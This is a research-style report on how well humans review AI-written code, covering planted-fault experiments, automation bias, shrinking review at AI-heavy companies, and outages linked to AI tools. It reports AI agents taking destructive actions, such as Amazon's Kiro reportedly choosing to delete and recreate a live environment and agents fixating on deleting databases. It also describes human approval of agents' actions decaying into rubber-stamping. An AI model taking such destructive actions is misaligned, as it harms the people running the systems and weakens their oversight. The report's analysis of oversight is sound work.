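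The developers did 24 reviews without an AI review, 24 with one by GPT-4, and 24 with a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers presented as an AI review.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All issues reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
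| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's comments made the reviews longer without helping developers find more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the planted issues as more severe than the extra ones GPT-4 reported. The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant, and there was no sign that the AI saved developers time.

GPT-4 had already pointed out 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had accepted those and then searched for the rest as well as they did without help, they would have ended up with about 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5). They ended up with 50%, so they found only about 8 of every 58 issues that GPT-4 had missed, or 14%. The issues GPT-4 missed may also have been hard for people, which would partly explain the shortfall. But the developers' comments also clustered on the lines that the AI had mentioned. Reviews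 that began with GPT-4's comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for reviews written without AI. Two colleagues who start from the same AI review are therefore less likely to catch what the other misses.

Each condition had only 24 reviews, so the estimate is imprecise. According to the paper's regression, GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a paper on AI review agents, still relies on this result when it warns against over-trusting AI reviews.

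The complete review gives some idea of what a better AI would change. Developers who received it kept nearly all of its comments, so they found nearly every fault. However, they detected few faults themselves, and they were about as confident as developers who had found half as many, so a reviewer's confidence is evidently a poor guide to what they have missed.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has submitted their own. This doesn't save time, but it means the reviewer still searches the code independently. The recommendation is consistent with the effect of the security instruction, which told people what kind of problem to look for but not where.

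Automation bias isn't inevitable. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which AI turned reviewers' comments into suggested corrections. Reviewers who could see the suggestions spent 5.5% longer on each change, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as the author's. When Meta collapsed the suggestions by default for reviewers, the extra time disappeared. The trial didn't count faults, so it is unclear whether the extra checking was worth the time.

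### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Experiments on AI-written code have so far measured attention and trust more than how well people detect faults. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers trusted such code too much, skipped careful review and rated it as more secure than human-written code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Unlike a separate reviewer, those people had helped to produce the code they were judging.

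The closest thing to a recent detection rate comes from *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an observational study of 14 people programming with an AI assistant. Only two caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed at once that the AI's code would let any user edit another user's profile, and the other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that had unresolved vulnerabilities. Two out of 14 is close to the rates for reviewers without security instructions, but the sample is tiny and the participants were writing software, not reviewing a colleague's.

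Reviewers react when code is labelled as AI-written. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-written and rotated the labels between participants. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. For one complex passage of 25 lines, the difference was about 15 seconds, or 60%.

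Participants spent longer on the labelled code, but their eyes moved in steps of the same length with or without the label. Shorter steps would have indicated closer, line-by-line reading, so the recordings don't support the claim, made by many participants, that they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to score who found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra seconds helped.

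The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 used it in their review. Some treated it as a specification and looked back and forth between the two to check that the code did what the prompt asked. This is a sensible way to find code that fails at its task, but it would not expose the shop's fault, because the prompt asked for a fix to the empty-basket crash and the code does that.

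Other evidence points to prejudice against AI. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals two fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. After participants had chosen the fix they preferred, the researchers told them that a person had written one and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted the bias.

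These results are compatible, because a developer can dislike the idea of AI-written code and still miss the faults in a particular piece of it. Participants in this experiment compared two fixes that had both passed the relevant tests, so their choices show which fix they preferred, not how many faults they could find.

### What makes a fault easy to miss

Large changes are harder to review. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, the odds of finding an issue in one of the two longest programs were about an eighth of those in a much shorter program, after adjustment for other factors. The programs also differed in content, however. *Empirical analysis of security related code reviews in npm packages* (2023) cites a study of the Chromium project in which reviewers were less likely to find vulnerabilities in changes that covered more directories.

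*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), the largest study of pull request size and file order, analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, if a file in a two-file change has a 50% chance of a comment, a file in a twelve-file change would have a chance of about 29% (odds of 0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

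A file's position in the review also affects whether reviewers find its faults. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In an experiment with 106 participants that Rahman and colleagues cite, reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. Tufano's team describes the same result in terms of odds, so the gap in detection rates may be smaller. Because of this ordering, a fault can be harder to find in a file called "totals" than in one called "basket".

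The effect on real projects appears much weaker. In the pull requests that Rahman's team studied, 56.7% of files in first position later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. This measure is crude because it counts more than half of all files as faulty, and a later bug fix to a file may not involve the lines changed in the pull request. Also, only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and alphabetical order puts different kinds of file at the top and the bottom. The order of files probably matters, but we can't tell how much from these percentages.

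Files in pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, and the rate was higher for both very small and very large pull requests. The researchers suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context. For example, a reviewer can easily read a twelve-line edit in full, but may not notice that it breaks a rule in a file they never opened.

Reviewers also commonly complain of missing context. Developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, who took part in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reported too little background information and too much switching between tasks. They generally preferred an AI tool that offered its review at the start over one that waited for questions, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. In Tufano's experiment, however, getting the AI's review at the start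 narrowed reviewers' attention.

Reviewers sometimes fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions. One participant in the 2022 experiment missed the outdated password protection and explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Another expected a different part of the software to set the protection method. Such assumptions become more tempting as a company adds automated checks, because reviewers can suppose that an earlier check has dealt with the problem.

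The biggest difference between these experiments and ordinary work may be that faults are rarer in ordinary work. Every change in the experiments contained at least one fault. At the incident rate of about 0.2% in Meta's older data, someone who reads ten changes a day would see about five that cause incidents in a working year. People who search X-rays of luggage for weapons miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare, and code reviewers probably behave similarly. None of the code review experiments varied how common faults were. But 20 of the 80 people who had missed a vulnerability found it once they knew it existed, which is consistent with detection depending partly on whether reviewers expect a fault.

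### Does review reduce later faults?

Field studies have had trouble confirming that projects that review more have fewer faults later, as we would expect if reviewers find about half of the faults. One reason is that most review findings concern maintainability rather than failures. Siy and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, found that 75% of the defects reviewers identified were of this kind, meaning that they would make the code harder to change later but didn't stop it working.

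The blog Entropic Thoughts points out that the share of review comments about defects depends on how much else reviewers write about, so critics of review are mistaken when they sometimes treat a low share as evidence that reviewers don't catch bugs. If a reviewer comments on both bugs in a change and also makes six comments about names and structure, only 25% of the comments concern bugs, even though the reviewer found every bug.

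A more direct approach compares code that received more review with code that received less. Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, cite a study in which unreviewed changes were twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. We would expect that ratio if reviewers caught half of all faults and the two groups were otherwise alike. The groups probably differed, though, because developers don't choose at random which changes to leave unreviewed. Some unreviewed changes may be urgent repairs that are riskier anyway, and others may be spelling corrections that skipped review because they are safe.

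Studies of whether review improves security also have conflicting results. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that review reduces security bugs, and a study of Chromium, whose results contradict the claim that more reviews and reviewers make software more secure.

The best-known dispute is over a finding by McIntosh and colleagues that code with greater review coverage and participation had fewer defects after release. Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original Qt data, then on Chrome. The apparent effect of review varied between releases and depended heavily on which variables the analyst kept. Models without review measures fitted the data at least as well as models with them. Past defects, code size and who wrote the code were much more reliable predictors. After discussing the results with Krutauz and colleagues,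 McIntosh agreed that review measures probably don't explain more than traditional ones.

The instability arises because the measures are closely related. A part of the code with many past defects also tends to have more reviewers and more changes that nobody discussed. Small choices in the analysis can then determine whether a statistical model attributes later defects to the lack of discussion or to the code's history of defects.

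This weakens the claim that more discussion or more reviewers will reduce defects. It is much less relevant to whether a company can stop reviewing, because Chrome required review for every change, so the study compared different amounts of review and had almost no unreviewed code. The planted-fault experiments are better evidence on that question. They show that a reader finds faults that would otherwise have remained, but not how many of those faults tests or users would soon have exposed.

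### The same limit before and after merge

Detection rates limit what human review can catch, whether it happens before or after merge. If reviewers recognise 52% of ordinary bugs and read every change with the same care, approval before merge stops at most 52 of every 100. Deferred review of every change finds the same 52, but later. If reviewers read only half of the merged changes, they find 26. For a flaw like the unchecked number, they find 21 of every 100 by reading every change and about 11 by reading half.

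Adding a second independent reader would raise a detection rate of 52% to 77%, and one of 21% to 38%. A company that struggles to find one reader per change could add a second for only a small share of changes. Reviewing later can change the detection rate when the reviewer has new evidence, such as error logs or actual orders, but none of these experiments tested that.

Meta's footnote about RADAR's incidents may mean that human reviewers would have caught none of them. If reviewers had a 21% chance of catching each of about 20 incidents, they would miss all 20 only about 1% of the time (0.79²⁰ ≈ 0.009). For that to be true, the faults would have to be considerably harder to see than those in the experiments.

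The main evidence that people can do better comes from formal inspection, in which several people prepare separately and then go through the code together in a meeting. Fagan's 1976 paper reported that inspections found 82% of the errors that anyone detected in one program. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from the experiments, because it leaves out errors that nobody ever found and because the inspections covered the design as well as the code.

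Having several people review a change takes many working hours. Krutauz and colleagues class a review as rushed if it goes faster than 200 lines an hour. If four people each read 1,000 lines at that speed and then meet to go through them at the same pace, they spend 40 working hours in total. No company could staff this for thousands of machine-written changes a week. But a 100-line change to the code that checks passwords would take four working hours in total, which is reasonable if a fault there could expose every customer's account.

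All of these rates are for accidental faults or faults that researchers planted as typical examples. Someone who hides a fault deliberately can choose one that reviewers are likely to miss, so the detection rate would probably be lower.

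## What happens to human review when AI multiplies the changes?

The reviewers in those experiments had a few pieces of code to read and no others waiting. At a company that uses AI heavily, the queue of changes to review can grow much faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines such a period at one company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

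### A company told to double its output

The company, which He and colleagues don't name, sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The company paid for AI coding tools without setting a budget.

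By April 2026, the average active developer at the company was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of changes were labeled as AI-written. The number of developers had also grown, so the total number of changes rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving each with about twice as many changes to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code each reviewer had to read probably more than doubled.

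The table shows how review changed. Its last two columns combine the percentages with the growth in volume, from 100 changes at the start to 310 at the end. These columns are accurate only if the percentages and the volume start from the same period.

| Changes with | Share at start | Share at end | Number at start | Number at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
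| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% | About 50 | About 150 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People were reviewing more changes than ever, about 2.4 times as many as before. But the number that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold.

Human review became less common across the whole company, whether a person or an AI had written the code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review as those without it. The AI-labelled changes also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

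### What the silent approvals mean

The trend at He's company is more informative than a single percentage like Vercel's. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while their silent approvals (human approvals with no written comment) roughly doubled. If reviewers had kept reading as closely and had found as much to say about each change, their comments would have roughly doubled too.

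The obvious explanation for the drop in human comments is that people read less carefully, but they may also have had less to say. By the end, an AI was reviewing most changes and could already have raised the points a colleague would once have made. AI-written code may also contain fewer of the untidy names and missing tests that attract comments. He and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they counted comments but didn't measure reading time.

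The waiting times suggest that reviewers were short of time. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a written human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times for all merged changes recovered in early 2026, but only because more changes skipped written human review. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the decline in human review was deliberate.

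### Why reverts didn't rise

The usual measures of quality barely changed. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and that share didn't rise when individual developers adopted AI. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%, perhaps because AI makes it easy to try something and abandon it.

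The steady revert rate is only weak evidence that the lost reviews had been catching very little, because losing even useful reviews would have raised the rate only slightly. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the faults in the changes they review, about the rate for ordinary bugs in the experiments. The share of all faults that get past human review would then rise from 55.5% (1 − 0.89 × 0.5) to 66% (1 − 0.68 × 0.5). If reverts rose in proportion, a revert rate of 2% would become about 2.4%.

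AI review could easily have offset an increase of that size. Anthropic says its own AI reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that caused past incidents. If AI review catches the same share of the faults that people would miss, then raising its coverage from 19% to 84% of changes would reduce the share of faults that escape both human and AI review from about 52% to 48%. The revert rate could therefore have held steady even if human reviewers had been doing valuable work, because AI review took over some of it.

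The damage may instead be real but slow to appear. AI-written changes increased most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so many of the changes had only a few months to fail. Microsoft's dormant fault took about four months to cause its outage. Worryingly, He and colleagues also estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. Without the company's bug reports, the researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

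The study checked whether authors had to repair their own AI-written changes more often. Within a week of merging one, an author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also more likely to open a new feature there, by nearly the same amount. This suggests that authors were busier rather than that the changes were worse. However, the check is crude. Authors opened a bug fix within a week of about 45% of all merged changes, so most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the change before them. The check also leaves out fixes by colleagues.

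The AI label is another weakness, because it is the company's own and He and colleagues don't know how it gets attached. If it tends to go on safer changes, AI-written code will look better than it is. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the two main AI tools, 36 had opened at least one pull request with the label, so the company's two records of AI use don't fully match. The company-wide trends in review don't depend on the label, but the AI tools, the kind of work and the review policy were all changing at the same time. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out harms that appear more slowly.

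### Who reviews agents' changes in public projects

Open-source projects review code in public, so researchers can compare many projects instead of studying one company. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined agent-written pull requests on GitHub in projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. They also compared agents' pull requests with people's in the projects that had both. The last row of the table divides their count of direct human comments by the number of pull requests.

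| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both | Human-written, same projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Direct human comments per 100 pull requests | 21 | 43 | 74 |

The 61.4% figure has more to do with the projects than with AI. In projects where both agents and people contributed, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the pull requests from each group. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Many of those projects may have one main developer who instructs the agent and merges the result without recording a review, though Duma and colleagues didn't test this.

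They also count a silent approval as no review, because they can't distinguish the two in the data. By that standard, the company in He's study would have had human review on only 21% of its changes at the end, a smaller share than in the open-source projects with both kinds of author.

About 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Someone can give such an instruction after seeing a failed check, without reading any code. The remaining comments, shown in the table's last row, are more likely to reflect reading, but they include thanks and brief approvals. A human-written pull request received about 70% more of these remaining comments than an agent-written one. Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for size or difficulty, so part of the gap may come from agents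 doing simpler tasks.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. More than 95% of the conversations that AI reviewers started were about defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also wrote about these, but 31% of their opening comments on human-written code were questions to understand it, such as why the author was removing something, compared with 17% on agent-written code.

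Conversations about agent-written code were also 11.8% longer. Some of the extra discussion was wasted. In one exchange, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one.

Code authors adopted 56.5% of the specific edits that people suggested and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. But AI reviewers made far more suggestions, 88,011 against 25,673, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted edits. A rejected suggestion can also be useful. Zhong and colleagues examined a sample of unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a reply and found that 28.7% were wrong, while in 24% of cases the author had fixed the problem another way. The drawback of AI review is that someone has to sort through about six suggestions to find one worth adopting, compared with about two from a colleague.

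The study can't show how much code went unreviewed, since it includes only changes that a person or an automated tool commented on. It also counts any pull request from a human account as human-written, even if an AI wrote the code.

### What gets merged

The evidence is inconsistent on whether AI-written changes merge less often. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) uses data on 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. In *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, a podcast on the report's findings, Lines reports that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human-written ones. But He and colleagues found no such gap between changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

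Both results could be correct. LinearB, which sells software for managing engineering teams, compares pull requests from different people doing different work, and people may use AI more for speculative attempts that nobody expects to merge. At He's company, everyone was working towards a target for merged pull requests, which gave colleagues a reason to approve each other's work. A high merge rate is also less reassuring once review has become more lenient.

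Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, 61.1% of whom said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests. If they still had doubts, 19.4% would block approval of a human-written pull request, and 43.9% would block an AI-written one. These answers are hard to reconcile with the doubling of silent approvals at a company where almost all the code was AI-written. The survey measured what reviewers believe they do, and a reviewer with twice the usual queue may not be able to review that strictly.

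### Merges with no review at all

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) found that merges with neither human nor AI review rose by 31.3% from each team's two quarters of lowest AI use to its two quarters of highest use. The report draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in about 4,000 teams.

This is a relative increase, and Faros doesn't give the starting level. The share of changes merged without review could have risen from 2% to about 2.6%, or from 20% to about 26%. It is also unclear whether Faros counted the number of such merges or their share. If it counted the number, higher output could explain much of the rise. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%, so the share would have risen by only about 13% (1.313 / 1.162).

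Faros also reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and monthly incidents by 57.9%. Together, these figures would imply that the number of pull requests fell by more than half (1.579 ÷ 3.427 ≈ 0.46), but Faros found that developers were merging more of them. The figures may come from different groups of companies, since not every company records every measure. Whatever the reason, it isn't safe to multiply or compare them as though they described the same teams.

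The method probably also exaggerates AI's effects. Faros published only the measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use, which leaves out anything that stayed the same. It had no comparison group of teams whose AI use didn't change. Faros also sells the kind of measurement and control the report recommends, so it benefits if engineering leaders are alarmed.

Most importantly for oversight, Faros can't connect a missing review to a later failure. In its data, unreviewed merges and incidents both rose as teams used more AI, but the incidents may have come from changes that people had reviewed. Faros would need to trace each incident to the change that caused it and check whether anyone had reviewed that change. The direction of its main result is still plausible, because reviewers at these companies were clearly falling behind. The median wait for a first review rose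 by 156.6%, and AI agents reviewed only 25% of pull requests, far fewer than at He's company.

### Fewer people who understand the code

Revert and incident counts measure what goes wrong with the software, not how many people could explain how it works. When one person writes a change by hand and another reads it, at least two people know something about it, but there may be nobody who does when an agent writes the change and a colleague approves it at a glance.

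In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well people understand code they have produced with AI. The 35 participants, including students, academics and professional developers, each completed one small Java task by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted faults in both solutions and in previously unseen code for a third task, and asked each participant to find them.

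| | Own code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Using AI saved about ten minutes of writing, but searching for faults took about thirty seconds longer and the detection rate was somewhat lower. For code this short, that trade-off is worthwhile. The last column shows a larger loss, in conditions similar to those of a colleague who silently approved a change or never opened it. That colleague would need about twice as long as someone who wrote the code by hand, and would still miss a third of the faults.

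The gap could be wider in practice. Each task involved a single method (a short named block of code), and participants looked for the faults in the same session. The chatbot was also a small model that failed one task every time the researchers gave it only the description. Participants often had to correct code before it worked, and five said that making mistakes had helped them know where to look. A current agent that succeeds at the first attempt gives its user less of that practice. Ten participants admitted checking the chatbot's code only superficially, and one called the consequences "a problem for my future self". Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

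Other experiments that Oertel and colleagues summarise had mixed results. In one, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar library, and those with AI help scored lower on a test afterwards. In another, students who built a website with a coding agent remembered much less about their code than students who used a chatbot, which suggests that understanding falls as the AI works more independently. But a third, with 21 participants, found no major difference between working with and without AI.

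People also feel that AI-written code is less their own. In a student experiment described in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), participants with AI help considered 44.6% of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 80.8% for participants without it. This matters at a company because someone has to maintain the code. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, twice the share for a human-written one. The paper reports that reviewers put more effort into AI-written changes when they can see who will maintain the code after it merges.

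The developer whose name is on a change may not understand it well enough to find a fault in it, though. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines the published views of four practitioners, all of whom hold the human responsible for the outcome. Yet it also quotes the remark "most code I don't read".

Knowledge of code can quickly become concentrated in one person, which matters if that person leaves. At the company in He's study, colleagues had not reviewed about 11% of a developer's changes at the start of the study and 32% by the end. The developer was also making twice as many changes by then, so the number that nobody else had reviewed rose about sixfold. If an agent wrote most of those changes, the developer may not have known them well either.

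At the online shop, this would matter when the customer complains about the wrong total. An engineer who had read the code for baskets, gift cards and discounts might guess the cause at once. One who had approved the fix without reading it would have to start from the beginning, while more customers paid the wrong amount. The shop would record one revert in either case. Unfamiliar code is also harder to review, so if fewer people know the code today, reviewers will probably catch fewer faults in the next change.

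AI can make up for some of this loss, since an agent can read a codebase and explain it on request. Six participants in Oertel's experiment already used AI this way. But code often doesn't show why someone chose one design over another. In the open-source reviews that Zhong and colleagues studied, authors adopted 75.8% of the suggestions in which people passed on knowledge of the project, such as its conventions, a higher rate than for any other kind of suggestion. AI reviewers rarely made such suggestions.

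Adams and colleagues at Meta recognise the same trade-off between fast approval and shared knowledge. Based on a network analysis, they judge it favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those that people typically review, but they add that the balance may shift as automation expands. Their judgement seems right for a runbook that deletes dead code, since engineers lose little by not reading about functions that no longer exist. The argument would be much weaker at He's company, where new features were among the fastest-growing kinds of change.

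A company could monitor this loss by counting, for each part of its codebase, how many current employees have written code there by hand or commented on a change in the past year. Approvals without comments wouldn't count. If the number for the payment code fell from six to one, managers would learn of the problem before customers noticed it.

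## What do outages and agent incidents show about human review?

Reports of individual failures can show how a particular fault reached users, which revert and incident rates can't. To do that, a report has to include whether an AI wrote the change, whether a person reviewed it before release, what detected the fault, and whether anyone could undo the change. Few published reports include all four, and the companies involved often dispute whether an AI wrote the change.

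### Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's summary of the report.

Amazon replied in February 2026 that user error, not AI, caused the failure. It said a misconfigured role had given the engineer broader permissions than expected, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon also said that the failure affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

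Although the two accounts disagree about blame, both point to the same missing control. AWS engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval for such a change, but here they didn't, according to the Financial Times report as summarised by The Decoder. By default, Kiro asks its user for authorisation before it acts, but this isn't an independent check, because the user is the person who wants the task done.

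A second person would have had a good chance of preventing this failure, because a request to delete a live environment is alarming even to someone who knows little about the task. The online shop's gift-card fault, by contrast, is hard to see because the code looks correct. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The Financial Times reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company, so the dispute was partly about which division had the problem.

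Three months later, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The figures for the two largest come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, contributed to the incident. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone released a change without following the formal process for documenting and approving it.

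Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If this was the incident of 2 March, the AI's mistake reached the live system through a person who failed to catch it. The engineer was much like a reviewer who trusts an AI's comments too readily.

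The outage of 5 March lost more than 50 times as many orders as the one on 2 March. It is weak evidence about how well reviewers find faults, because the change bypassed the approval process. It does show that the effectiveness of a rule requiring approval depends on the software that enforces it.

### The approval rules that followed

Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. According to NDTV, engineers working on these systems had to document each change in an internal tool, pass automated checks based on the company's reliability rules and have two people review the change. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, described the aim as "controlled friction".

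*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would also need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Canadian Occupational Safety (*Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*) that this claim was inaccurate, and says it has not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The denial is compatible with the reset if the reset applied to every change in the 335 systems, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

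A rule that covers all changes to critical systems is probably better than one limited to AI-assisted changes, because nobody has to decide which changes count as AI-assisted. That would be hard to decide in a case like that of 2 March, where a person acted on the AI's advice. The automated checks may matter more than the second reviewer, though, because software can block any change that lacks the reviewers' approval, including one that never reached them, as happened on 5 March.

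Canadian Occupational Safety calls the reset a large-scale experiment in restoring human checks. It would be hard to learn much from the result, because Amazon chose the systems for their importance, not at random. Amazon also began the reset after an unusually bad period, so outages would probably have become less frequent anyway.

Another Amazon executive, Amazon Security vice president Eric Brandwine, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Hembree (2026) quotes the interview in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* and adds that Amazon sells AI agents, which are worth less to customers if a person has to approve every step.

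Brandwine compares reviewers to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after many false ones. Brandwine gives no measurements, but the comparison fits the growth in silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied. Amazon's alternative is to give each agent its own identity in the logs and hold the person who deployed it responsible for what it does. This makes it easier to establish who caused an outage and may make people more careful about what they delegate, but it doesn't add anyone who might notice a fault before it causes an outage.

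Brandwine also describes agents that fixate on one destructive solution, such as upgrading a database by deleting and recreating it. He says explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked much better than forbidding it. If the agent avoids the action, a reviewer doesn't have to catch it, but a company still needs a permission limit in case the explanation fails.

### Outages that began outside code review

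Some of the largest recent outages started with events that code review doesn't cover. In October 2025, two copies of an automated AWS program that manages internet addresses interfered with each other. One applied an out-of-date plan, and the other then deleted the address record that had just gone live. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that DynamoDB, a widely used database service, was down for nearly three hours and that other services were affected for about fourteen. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that the published cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code, and warns that people who blame every outage on a language model will miss how it happened.

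A month later, Cloudflare had an outage of nearly six hours. An engineer's change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which made a file too large for the program that read it, and the program crashed. To prevent this, someone reviewing the permissions change would have had to know about the other program's size limit, or someone reviewing that program would have had to anticipate the file growing. Paddo found the same combination in an outage of Microsoft's Azure Front Door that October, where ordinary customer settings triggered a dormant bug.

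Each of these outages required both a software defect and a trigger. Reviewers had a chance to catch the defect when it was merged, perhaps months earlier, but the trigger came from data, settings or an automated process, which often get less review than code. Similarly, Microsoft's Windows fault lay dormant until exposed by certain loads.

### Basecamp 5 and the sum of small changes

37signals, a software company, let its designers use AI agents to program much of the last stage of Basecamp 5, its project management product. David Heinemeier Hansson, a co-owner, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that each pull request might briefly have seemed justifiable by itself, but that their combined effect "destroyed the architecture of the system". Programmers then repaired the damage by hand.

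Pipeline Mag's *37signals' Basecamp 5 Passed Every Pull Request Review, Then Broke* (2026), an AI-generated article that quotes the podcast transcript, goes further in its headline than Hansson did. He said that each change could perhaps have been justified, but he did not say that a careful reviewer had approved it, so it is unclear how much review the changes received. Still, his account describes damage that even excellent reviewers would tend to miss when reviewing one change at a time.

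The online shop could run into the same problem. Suppose its designers ask agents for 30 special offers over two months, and each agent adds a separate ten-line rule to the code that calculates totals. Each rule works as requested and passes its tests. But any two offers might apply to the same order, so 30 rules create 435 possible pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2), and the thirtieth rule alone adds 29 of them. By then, nobody can safely alter the calculation, even though no single change contained a mistake.

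Each decision looks reasonable, because the new offer is useful and one more rule makes the code only slightly worse. The harm comes from the combined effect of these decisions, which no reviewer is responsible for judging. A reviewer who found more faults per change wouldn't solve this, because no single change is faulty.

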